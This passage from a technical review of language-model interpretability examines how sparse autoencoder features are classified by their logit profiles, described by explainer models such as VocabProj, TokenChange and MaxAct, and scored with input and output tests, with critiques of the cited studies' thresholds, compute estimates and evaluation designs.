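Liu and Deng classify features without using token sets. They started with 23 candidate measures, many of them nearly redundant, and kept three that were only moderately correlated. They call a feature "semantic" if it passes all three.

**Levenshtein similarity.** The Levenshtein distance $D_{ij}$ between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by $L_{ij}$, the length of the longer token, averaging over all 45 pairs of the top $k = 10$ tokens and subtracting the result from 1 gives

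$$\text{LevenSim} = 1 - \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{D_{ij}}{L_{ij}}.$$

" Dashboard" and " dashboard" differ in one character out of ten, so their similarity is 0.9.

**Cosine similarity.** This is the same average, with the cosine between the two tokens' embedding vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$ in place of the string comparison:

$$\text{CosineSim} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}.$$

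It measures how closely the model itself relates the tokens, whatever their spelling.

**Top-100 entropy.** Applying softmax to the 100 highest scores gives a set of proportions $p_i$, whose entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{100} e^{\ell_j}} .$$

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the weight and $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ if all 100 tokens have equal weight. A feature passes if its entropy is low.

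None of these measures has a natural cutoff. In layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, each has a smooth distribution, with no gap between meaningful and meaningless features. Liu and Deng therefore inspect features by hand at various settings, then set each cutoff at the measure's median in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They use the same three cutoffs at every other layer. For the last column of the table, they set the cutoffs at the 25th and then the 75th percentile of strictness instead.

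| Model | Layer used for calibration | Levenshtein, at least | Cosine, at least | Entropy, at most | Mean pass rate | Loosest to strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.612 | 24.0% | 50.4% to 9.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.550 | 25.6% | 50.5% to 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.911 | 20.8% | 33.4% to 6.9% |

The calibration guarantees that half the features at one layer pass each test, so the joint pass rate depends on that choice and on how far the tests overlap. Gemma's joint rate of a quarter therefore doesn't show that a quarter of its features have a meaningful output. Moving the cutoffs changes the joint rate fivefold. The rates also can't be compared between models, because each model has its own cutoffs. An entropy of 0.55 corresponds to two or fewer tokens with equal shares, while Llama's limit of 2.9 corresponds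 to about 18.

### Does passing the test mean anything?

Liu and Deng checked their classification with a language model and with ablations. For the first check, they gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct the top five tokens of a feature and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. They did this for 1,000 passing and 1,000 failing features at each of eight layers in each of the three models studied, with no indication of which features had passed. Agreement between Llama's answers and the test, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That average includes the tests of encoder directions against token embeddings. For logit profiles alone, kappa was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three models.

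The comparison was easier than it sounds, because the "failing" features had failed all three tests. The judge never saw features that passed one or two, and there must be many of them, possibly half the dictionary at the layer used for calibration. The high kappa shows that the tests sort the extremes well, but it is little help with a borderline feature.

The ablation experiment tested whether the profile predicts a real effect. The researchers sampled 100 passing features at each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama. They ran the model on the text that activates each feature most, stopping at the token where the activation peaks. They then set the feature to zero and measured how much the logit of its top token changed. For comparison, they ablated a feature that had failed all three tests, was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length.

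The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the passing features, depending on the layer, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. These are total effects, because later layers could respond to the ablation. They suggest that compensation of the kind McGrath and colleagues found does not usually cancel the effect expected from a strong profile.

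Two details of the design inflate the contrast. Both ablations were scored on the passing feature's top token, so a comparison feature with a strong effect on some other token would still appear to have little effect. The features were also matched on the length of their decoder directions, but not on the activations that multiply them. The passing feature was at the peak of its strongest example, while the comparison feature only had to be active there. This second problem also affects the researchers' broader measure, the change in the whole next-token distribution, which was again much larger for passing features. The result is good evidence that a passing feature affects its top token, but weaker evidence that failing features do little.

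### What the criteria miss

String similarity depends on spelling, so a list of words with related meanings can score low. With leading spaces counted, " house", " mouse" and " horse" have an average similarity of 0.78, while " sparrow", " finch" and " eagle" score 0.18, just under the cutoff for Gemma-2-9B. The cosine test is meant to reject lists like the first, but passing it doesn't make up for the second list's low string similarity, because a feature must pass every test. Translations can also score low, especially across scripts. Many conceptual features still pass because their lists mix synonyms with variants of the same word. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes " freezer", " refrigeration", " ice", " chilled", " coldest", " refrigerated", " frozen" and " freezing".

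The judge used a broader definition of coherence than the test. Under its instructions, planets, kitchen appliances and the same word in several languages all counted as coherent. It would probably have rated a list of bird names coherent too, but a feature with such a list could pass the cosine and entropy tests, fail on spelling and so never reach the judge.

Entropy has a different problem because it depends on the scale of the scores. If one token scores 2 and the other 99 score 0, the entropy is 4.53, close to the maximum. Multiplying every score by 5 lowers the entropy to 0.05 without changing the ranking or the shape of the histogram. Liu and Deng put each decoder direction through the final norm, which removes differences in length, but the result still depends on the model's gains and the size of its unembedding vectors. They report that without this normalisation, entropies cluster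 near the maximum.

The effect is clear in their other projection, which maps encoder directions onto token embeddings. There, the entropy cutoff for Gemma-2-2B is 4.6048, and the maximum possible value is 4.6052. When scores are this small, entropy is approximately $\ln 100$ minus half the variance of the top 100 scores. The test therefore mostly measures how large the differences between scores are, and a feature can pass with an almost flat distribution.

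*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses an entropy without this defect. It divides the absolute value of each score by the sum of all the absolute values,

$$s_w = \frac{|\ell_w|}{\sum_v |\ell_v|},$$

and computes the entropy of the resulting proportions over the whole vocabulary. Scaling every score leaves this unchanged. Adding a constant does not, so anyone who uses it has to centre the profile in the same way each time. Kurtosis is indifferent to both scale and centring, which makes it the safer measure of how far a profile's outliers stand out, although it can't tell whether those outliers have anything in common.

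Top-ten tests can also miss features with very broad effects. A partition feature shifts tens of thousands of tokens, and the top ten may look unrelated. Histogram statistics and token sets can detect such a feature, while top-ten tests can detect a small cluster that no set in the library contains. When screening a whole dictionary, it is useful to run both kinds of test and inspect the features that only one of them flags.

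### Tied embeddings and the early layers

Pass rates vary with depth, and the pattern depends on whether the model has tied embeddings. In both Gemma 2 models, which have tied embeddings, the rate for logit profiles is high in the first layers, falls through the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has untied embeddings, it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer. The choice of cutoffs affects the shapes of these curves far less than it affects the average rates. As Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, each curve kept a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original.

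The rise in late layers fits the role of those layers, and it also appears in neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of GPT-2 medium until just before the output, where suppression neurons predominate. They found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models, which have untied embeddings, so tied embeddings can't be the cause.

The high pass rates in Gemma's first layers are harder to interpret, because in a model with tied embeddings a coherent logit profile may only reflect the current word, as with the dashboard feature. The risk is greatest in the earliest layers, where the residual stream still contains the current token's embedding. A feature that helps reconstruct that embedding will have a decoder direction close to it, so its logit profile will list the word that activated the feature.

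Several findings suggest that most coherent early profiles describe the input in this way. Llama has its early peak only when encoder directions are projected onto input embeddings, though this isn't a controlled comparison because Llama also differs from Gemma in its training and its SAEs. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that many features in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, another model with tied embeddings, mainly reflect simple statistics of the input. Early layers also normally repeat the input. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared what MLP neurons read with what they write in 12 models. They found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to strengthen the direction they detect by writing a similar one, while later neurons tend to remove it.

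Tying seems to move the early layers further from the output, even though both ends of the model share a matrix. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B and found that training had shaped the shared matrix mainly for prediction. After a linear alignment, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix and only 0.53 with its input matrix.

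They then trained a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that learns a correction for each layer, and measured how far its predictions were from the model's final ones. At the input layer the gap was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one. The early layers of the tied model were therefore harder to translate into predictions, even though tying makes their raw projections look more coherent.

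There is some evidence that logit profiles in early layers are informative about the output. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, ablating a passing feature changed its top token's logit by a median of 1.36, against 0.04 for the comparison feature. But a change of 1.36 only multiplies or divides a token's odds by about four. If the token is the current word, it is usually very unlikely to be the next word, and lowering its probability from one in a million to one in four million makes no practical difference to the text.

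A coherent profile in a tied model doesn't always just repeat the feature's input. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-9B-IT, features that distinguish informal language only in Hebrew or Russian often have English words at the top of their profiles. Such a feature can't simply be repeating its input, but anyone who saw only the token list would think it was a feature of English.

A coherent profile from the first few layers of a model with tied embeddings is best treated as a description of the input until an intervention shows otherwise. This applies to GPT-2, the Gemma 2 models and the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters. In models with untied embeddings, such as Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia, OLMo 2 and the larger Qwen3 models, an incoherent early profile is equally uninformative, because the unembedding decodes early layers badly. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found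 that the logit lens's top predictions in early layers are mostly uncommon tokens, probably because the vocabulary has so many of them.

### Features without a token profile

A feature that fails every test may still have a specific function. Many features influence the next token only by changing what later layers do, most obviously through attention. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine how much attention each position gets. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices and calculated how much attention each feature would give every other feature. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys receive over 95% of its attention. This is true of 39.5% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 53.8% in Gemma-2-9B and 9.8% in Llama.

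These rates depend on thresholds as much as the semantic ones do, and the calculation compares each feature with the entire dictionary, though only a small part is active on any real text. Ablations still support the classification. In 93% to 100% of pairs, removing a query specialist disturbed the predicted head's attention pattern more than removing a comparison feature did. In the Gemma models, features that fail the semantic tests tend to interact more strongly with attention than those that pass, but the two groups overlap widely, and a feature can both promote tokens and direct attention.

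Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons that switch off an attention head by increasing its attention to the first token of the text. Heads often attend to this token when they aren't needed, because it contributes almost nothing. For the median head in GPT-2 medium, the first token's output is 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens. The logit profile of such a neuron would not show that it switches off a head.

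Dense latents, which are SAE features active on more than a tenth of all tokens, are another large source of unreadable profiles. Their frequent activation also makes them hard to interpret from their activating texts. Researchers had suspected that they were by-products of training. To test this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions that dense latents occupy from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, whereas removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features made little difference. The model's own activations must therefore contain signals that are present nearly all the time.

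Some dense latents track position, such as the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others are active on content words like nouns and verbs. For about 40% of the dense latents in layer 25, more than a fifth of the encoder direction, on the researchers' measure, lies in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The logit profiles of these latents are especially misleading, because their top tokens are typically junk entries that rarely appeared in training, yet ablating some of these latents noticeably changes how spread out the model's predictions are. The effect shrinks when the final norm's scale is held fixed, which suggests the same mechanism as in entropy neurons.

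Dense latents can have clear profiles too. In layer 25, close to the output, Sun and colleagues found 114 features that promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter, 21 of them dense. For one of these, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens begin with R. This effect on the output is real and specific, but Liu and Deng instructed their judge to reject tokens that only share a few letters.

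The hardest cases are what Sun's group calls context-binding latents, found mostly in the middle layers. They come in pairs with opposite directions, and each pair seems to indicate which of a text's main topics is current. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers steered with such pairs, a language model given examples from the same document could usually match the resulting text to one of the two topics, and found only 2% to 5% of the results unclear. With examples from other documents, it found 53% to 80% unclear. If these latents take their meaning from the context, no fixed ranking of the vocabulary can describe them. Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, so a token list may also be the wrong way to describe some of the rest.

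## Turning logit effects into a written description

An explainer model turns a list of tokens into a sentence, which can hide how little the tokens have in common. A reader would recognize a hundred unrelated tokens as noise, but might not suspect it from a fluent sentence about their common theme. The description's reliability therefore depends on which tokens the explainer gets, what information it gets about them, and whether it may answer that they have nothing in common.

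### VocabProj, TokenChange and MaxAct

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the explainer for both of their output-centric methods. VocabProj needs only the model's weights:

1. Compute the feature's logit profile.
2. Take the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
3. Ask the explainer for one specific sentence about what the tokens have in common.

TokenChange needs the model to run:

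1. Draw 32 random passages of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public collection of text.
2. Run the model on them and record the logit of every vocabulary token at every position.
3. Clamp the feature to a high value, run the same passages again and record the new logits.
4. Average each token's change over all positions and passages.
5. Give the explainer the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking.

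For $K$ passages of $T$ tokens, the average change for token $w$ is

$$\Delta_w = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\pi^{\text{clamped}}_{k,t,w} - \pi_{k,t,w}\right),$$

so with these settings each average covers 1,024 positions.

MaxAct, the input-centric method in the comparison, searches a much larger collection of text and gives the explainer the passages with the highest activations and their activation values. Some versions add passages with weaker activations. For SAE features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the MaxAct descriptions already on Neuronpedia. To check that this was fair, they generated their own descriptions for 1,080 features, using the five strongest passages for each. The two sets passed the input test at similar rates, 0.46 for Neuronpedia's and 0.48 for their own. For MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, they also included a variant from the research lab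 Transluce, which generates several candidate descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the activations.

### What the model runs add

VocabProj measures only a feature's direct effect, while TokenChange measures its total effect, including changes that attention carries to later positions. If a middle-layer feature causes a later layer to promote " Paris", that token may be missing from the logit profile but prominent in the TokenChange list. For a feature in the last layer, the two rankings should be almost the same, since there are no later layers for it to affect.

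Gur-Arieh and colleagues call VocabProj correlative and TokenChange causal. The first label is slightly too weak, because VocabProj scores do describe a causal effect along the direct path.

TokenChange results depend on the choice of passages and the clamping value. Random passages rarely contain the text that normally activates a feature, and one as rare as the dashboard feature described earlier would probably be inactive at all 1,024 positions. TokenChange would then show the effect of forcing the feature on in unrelated text, which is close to what steering does but may differ from the feature's usual role. Averaging can also hide an effect that depends on context, such as promoting " year" only after the name of an event.

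Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the two methods often gave similar descriptions. *From Input to Output* (2026), which presents an agent for interpreting SAE features, still weights them differently. The agent forms its first hypothesis from activating texts, treats the VocabProj tokens only as a prior, and relies on measured token changes as evidence about the output. The stated reason is that VocabProj isn't reliable enough across layers to serve as the ground truth.

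### One feature from token list to sentence

A feature's written description can be based on the tokens most associated with its output. For feature 5635 in a Gemma Scope SAE for the layer 19 MLP of Gemma 2 2B, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the blog version of the researchers' paper, lists these tokens as "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year".

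In the VocabProj prompt, the researchers describe such a list as tokens "related to a specific vector". They warn the explainer that the list may contain noise, such as symbols or programming jargon, and tell it to ignore differences of language. They then ask for a specific sentence about the vector's meaning or function. They don't tell the explainer that the feature raises or lowers the scores of these tokens.

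The explainer's answer was that the feature represents "concepts related to time measurement such as days, weeks, weekends, and months" and probably has to do with scheduling or planning events. The first part is a fair summary, but the second is a guess about the feature's purpose that the published tokens don't support.

The TokenChange description also mentions time periods, particularly weeks and weekends, and programming or markup elements for building templates. The mention of templates probably comes from a few stray tokens on the list.

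The feature is most active on "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", which MaxAct summarised as references to political events and milestones. "Political" is too narrow for a race or a funeral. Combined with the tokens the feature promotes, these words suggest phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day", so a more useful description would be "promotes a unit of time after the name of an event". None of the three methods could easily have produced this description, because each explainer was given information about either the feature's inputs or its outputs, but not both.

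### Combining the evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two kinds of ensemble. The first, Ensemble Raw, pools the evidence in a single prompt. An input section lists tokens with their activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and an output section lists the tokens from VocabProj, TokenChange or both. The explainer has to state in one or two sentences what triggers the feature and what the feature then does, and it may connect the two if they are related. A worked example in the prompt describes a neuron that detects verbs ending in "-ing" and then promotes words about direction or movement. For an ensemble of VocabProj and TokenChange alone, the researchers put both token lists into the VocabProj prompt.

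The second, Ensemble Concat, joins the finished descriptions end to end. This needs no further call to the explainer and loses nothing, but it can't add a connection that none of the descriptions contains. For feature 5635, the result would mention political events and units of time without relating them.

They also had a language model summarise the separate descriptions, hoping for a more coherent result. These summaries consistently did worse, while ensembles of all three methods generally scored best. The researchers don't explain why. It may be because a model given only the finished sentences can't check a doubtful one, such as the remark about scheduling, against the tokens. Shortening the text may also remove the specific words that make a description useful.

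### Cost

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated the computation needed to describe every MLP neuron in three Gemma 2 models, in floating-point operations:

| Method | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct, about 25,000 passages of 128 tokens | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| VocabProj | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| TokenChange | 9.9 × 10¹³ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

They conclude that the output-centric methods need two to three orders of magnitude less compute than MaxAct, or seven to eight if MaxAct searches a collection as large as The Pile. For SAE features, they expect all three methods to need roughly ten times more compute.

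The VocabProj figure matches the compute needed to multiply the output vectors of the 2B model's roughly 240,000 neurons by the unembedding, but the TokenChange figure appears to be far too low. At the same compute per token as MaxAct, it covers running the model on only about 8,000 tokens in total, but every neuron needs its own clamped run. With 1,024 tokens per neuron, that comes to about 245 million tokens. MaxAct processes 3.2 million tokens once and records all the neurons together, so TokenChange would need about 77 times as much compute on this sample, or perhaps half that if its runs reused results from the layers below the clamp.

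TokenChange still takes less compute than MaxAct for up to about 3,000 features, or for any number of features if MaxAct would have to search the whole of The Pile. It is better suited to examining a shortlist of features than to labelling a full dictionary, which VocabProj can do with little compute.

These estimates leave out the cost of the explainer. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI put the price of a million explanations at $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for prompts of nearly 1,000 tokens. For a large dictionary described with VocabProj, writing the sentences may well cost more than computing the profiles.

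### Explainers that use logits

In 2024, EleutherAI tried giving an explainer model the top promoted tokens. Adding this kind of information didn't significantly improve the scores of its explanations for GPT-2 or Llama-3 8B features, and sometimes led the explainer to focus on irrelevant details. However, the scores measured how well an explanation identified activating text, so correctly describing a feature's effect on the output would have done little to raise them.

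One of EleutherAI's examples shows what those scores missed. A feature in a Pythia model was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, in which the explainer found no useful pattern. The tokens the feature promoted most were " her", " she", " herself" and other forms of the same pronouns. When given these tokens, the explainer revised its explanation to include female pronouns.

Neuronpedia now offers explainers with and without logits. The explainer *oai_token-act-pair*, based on a method OpenAI developed for neurons, and the newer *np_max-act* use only activating text. The explainers *np_token-act-pair-logits*, *np_max-act-logits* and *np_acts-logits-general* also use promoted tokens.

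| Explainer type | Activating text | Logit evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *oai_token-act-pair* | Tokens paired with activations | None |
| *np_token-act-pair-logits* | Tokens paired with activations | Top positive logits |
| *np_max-act* | 24 tokens around the peak, and the peak token | None |
| *np_max-act-logits* | The same, plus the token after the peak | Top 10 positive logits |
| *np_acts-logits-general* | The same, plus the token after the peak | Top 10 positive logits |

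*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) explains why Neuronpedia introduced np_max-act-logits. Its examples come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. Transcoder features also have decoder directions, so the logit profile works the same way. For one feature in Gemma 2 2B, the older OpenAI-style explainer described a mixture of locations, political words and code, while np_max-act-logits produced "cities" because the top tokens were all cities.

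Another feature shows that the logits don't always help. The older method labeled it "citation numbers" and the new one labeled it "say 8", although its top tokens had nothing to do with 8. The new label came from the examples, in which an 8 always followed the peak token. This is weaker evidence of an effect than it seems, because the 8 would be there in the text whether or not the feature helped predict it. Someone who wants to steer with the feature would need to test "say 8" by intervening.

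Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, use a more detailed prompt for features of the Qwen3-30B-A3B model. Their explainer, GPT-5.5, receives:

- five of the strongest activating passages and five random ones, since the strongest tend to be so similar that the explainer fixes on their surface wording
- the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens, with scores, in separate lists
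- the feature's layer, as a tiebreaker, because features in deep layers are more likely to be about the output

The explainer returns a phrase, preferably of two to six words, with a confidence rating. Labels for output features follow a fixed form, such as "Say however" or "Don't Say apology", so a reader can tell whether a label describes the input or the output. If neither kind of evidence is coherent, the explainer must return "Uninterpretable".

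Under the prompt's rules, when the activating texts and the logits suggest different descriptions, the explainer should choose the clearer signal and not force them into a single account. This prevents invented connections, but it can also omit part of a real one. For example, feature 5635 could be labeled "political events" or "Say unit of time", although a useful description needs both.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) shows that a description doesn't always need an explainer. Its WeightLens method for transcoders uses the weights to find tokens that might activate a feature, then runs the model to confirm them. It can then add promoted tokens whose scores are outliers in the logit profile, more than 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2 or 4.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Finally, it merges different forms of the same word. A fixed quota of 50 tokens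 pads a weak list with noise. WeightLens avoids this because a bell-shaped profile would have only one or two tokens above its thresholds.

Having GPT-4o mini rewrite the token lists gave comparable scores overall. The researchers regard the promoted tokens as optional because they may be noisy and WeightLens doesn't validate them. The method found confirmed input tokens for only 25% to 59% of features, depending on the model, so it covers the simpler features in the dictionary.

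Their other method, CircuitLens, can describe effects on whole phrases. It has the model generate 15 tokens after a feature's peak, estimates how much the feature contributed to each one, and marks the affected tokens for the explainer. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B is active on "on" and certain verbs, and contributes to phrases like "the basis of" and "based on". A logit profile covers only the next token, so it could at best show the start of such a phrase. CircuitLens takes more compute than a logit profile, however, because every generated token needs a forward and a backward pass.

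*VASAE* (2026) goes further in avoiding sentence descriptions. It aligns dictionary directions with vocabulary tokens, so each aligned feature is named after a token. For a sentence about a cafe on Baker Street, features in the shallow and middle layers have names such as "located", "Street" and "corner". These words are also in the sentence, so the names may reflect only the input.

Many new pipelines still leave out logits. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) has Claude describe each feature from its 25 strongest examples. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses snippets from across the activation range, which is a reasonable choice for a text detector.

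### How the descriptions fail

The wording of a description depends on the prompt and the explainer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that output-centric methods and ensembles are sensitive to the choice of prompt. For VocabProj, they tried two other general prompts and some with worked examples for each model, but saw no significant improvement. Changing the explainer can also change the label. On Neuronpedia, np_max-act-logits labeled an early Gemma 2 2B feature "con" with Gemini 2.0 Flash and "science/tech" with GPT-4.1 nano. For a Llama feature, two different explainers both produced "consciousness". Running a second explainer is an easy check, although both can produce the same wrong label.

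**Some methods mix up promoted and suppressed tokens.** VocabProj and TokenChange use both ends of the ranking, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't distinguish between promoted and suppressed concepts. A feature that suppresses apologies could therefore be described as "apologies", and someone who amplified it expecting more apologies would get fewer. When the negative end is just noise, half of the explainer's evidence is noise. Neuronpedia avoids the mix-up by showing only positive logits, but this leaves no useful output-side evidence for suppression features. Separate, labelled lists like those of Zhuo and colleagues solve both problems.

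**Common words can crowd the list.** Shu and colleagues point out that frequent words often have long embedding vectors, which can give them high scores even when other words describe the feature better. The same common words would then recur on the token lists of many unrelated features. Shu and colleagues mention an alternative that selects the set of words with the most mutual information with the feature.

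**The explainer looks for a theme in noise.** For a feature in layer 5 of Gemma 3 27B, np_acts-logits-general gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a list of promoted tokens, mostly short fragments in Arabic and other scripts. The activating tokens included "Lookout", "locked" and "DIAG". The explainer was supposed to answer in 3 to 20 words. Instead, it tried one abstract pattern after another without settling on one, and Neuronpedia stored the whole draft as the explanation. This failure is easy to spot, but a tidy phrase based on the same evidence would have looked like a successful label.

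**Some features don't correspond to particular words.** Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that output-centric methods may struggle with positional features, like the position-tracking latents described earlier. The explainer might get an arbitrary list of tokens and write a vague or invented description. A better way to find these features is to measure how strongly their activation depends on position. EleutherAI did this for GPT-2 and found that positional features made up less than 0.1% of the features in each layer.

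## Testing whether a description fits the feature

A description can be wrong about when a feature is active, what it does, or both. Most scoring methods check only when the feature is active, which is a poor guide to what it does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Jing Huang's group that neurons from an OpenAI study lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels. They therefore evaluate every description with two tests, one for inputs and one for outputs.

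### The input test

This is the test that produced the pass rates for the four projections. In full:

1. Give the description to a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and ask for five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones.
2. Run the model under study on all ten sentences and record the feature's highest activation in each.
3. Average the five values in each group, and pass the description if the activating sentences have the higher average.

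The test uses the highest activation in a sentence because a feature may respond to a single token. Gemini's instructions are to interpret the description literally, use its words, and make the neutral sentences completely unrelated to it.

An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a wrong description will usually give two averages of zero, and this test counts a tie as a fail. An ordinary MLP neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so a wrong description should pass about half the time. Input scores for SAE features therefore aren't comparable with those for neurons.

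### The output test

1. Pick two other features at random.
2. Give the model three open-ended prompts: "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:".
3. Clamp the described feature at every position and let the model write up to 25 tokens. Do this at two positive and two negative values for each prompt, which gives 12 texts.
4. Produce 12 texts for each of the random features in the same way.
5. Show a judge (GPT-4o mini) the description and the three sets of texts, and make it choose the set that matches.
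6. Pass the description if the judge chooses the right set. Guessing succeeds a third of the time.

One published set of texts is for a feature described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". All six texts from positive clamping mention an epidemic, an emergency or a crisis, even when the subject is flies in a restaurant or worms in a barn. The six from negative clamping are about films, prices and software, so half of the texts the judge received for this feature were uninformative.

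The same clamping value can leave one feature's output almost unchanged and reduce another's to gibberish. The test therefore fixes the size of the effect and searches for the value that produces it. It measures the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the normal next-token probabilities $p$ and the steered ones $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p_w \ln\frac{p_w}{q_w}.$$

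Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two levels, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose a feature promotes a group of tokens that together have a 10% chance of coming next, without changing any other relative odds. Raising that chance to about 42% gives a divergence of 0.25, and raising it to about 57% gives 0.5.

Features can only be compared when the interventions on them are equally strong, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. A strong enough intervention makes the model produce the same output whatever the prompt, and that output is trivially easy to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried intervention levels of 0.5 and 1 on 800 Gemma features. The scores were similar, but the texts degenerated, and a feature for buying things produced long runs of the word "purchase".

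The match is only approximate because the researchers measured divergence on just the first token after each prompt. Two features with the same effect on that token can still differ in how much they change the next 24 tokens.

### The scores

The experiment covered four models. From each SAE, the researchers drew 40 random features per layer, for a total of 4,160 in Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 in Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 in GPT-2 small. They added 80 MLP neurons per layer from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. Each cell below gives the input score and then the output score, as percentages averaged over layers:

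| Method | Gemma 2, residual SAEs | Gemma 2, MLP SAEs | Llama-3.1, residual SAEs | Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| MaxAct, Transluce variant | – | – | – | 89.8 / 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
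| Ensemble Raw, MaxAct + VocabProj | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 86.7 / 40.7 |
| Ensemble Raw, MaxAct + TokenChange | 67.0 / 61.9 | 56.4 / 46.2 | 37.2 / 68.0 | 87.2 / 41.7 |
| Ensemble Raw, VocabProj + TokenChange | 53.1 / 63.0 | 24.3 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 67.4 | 72.4 / 44.3 |
| Ensemble Raw, all three | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| Ensemble Concat, all three | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |
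| 95% interval, input | ±2.1 to 2.2 | ±1.8 to 2.2 | ±2.2 to 2.8 | ±1.2 to 1.8 |
| 95% interval, output | ±2.1 to 2.2 | ±2.1 to 2.2 | ±2.5 to 2.8 | ±1.9 |

On the input test, MaxAct beats VocabProj for every kind of feature, by 6 to 36 points when the remaining GPT-2 and Llama SAEs are included.

On the output test, VocabProj scores highest for Gemma's residual features at 56.5%, followed by TokenChange at 54.9% and MaxAct at 49.2%. These figures include lucky guesses. If the judge guesses at random whenever it can't tell, it actually recognised about 35%, 32% and 24% of the features, respectively.

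Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the output-centric methods win the output test across all models and feature types. Their own numbers are more mixed:

| Features | VocabProj minus MaxAct, output test | TokenChange minus MaxAct, output test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, residual SAEs | +7.3 | +5.7 |
| Gemma 2, MLP SAEs | +2.1 | +5.2 |
| Llama-3.1, residual SAEs | −7.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1, MLP SAEs | −1.4 | +3.5 |
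| Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons | +8.9 | +6.9 |
| GPT-2, residual SAEs | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-2, MLP SAEs | +4.3 | +2.5 |

Several of these differences are within the margin of error, but VocabProj's deficit on Llama's residual features exceeds it. TokenChange is the safer choice on this evidence because it is never clearly worse than MaxAct, a result that fits TokenChange's use of total effects.

### Ensembles, layers and feature types

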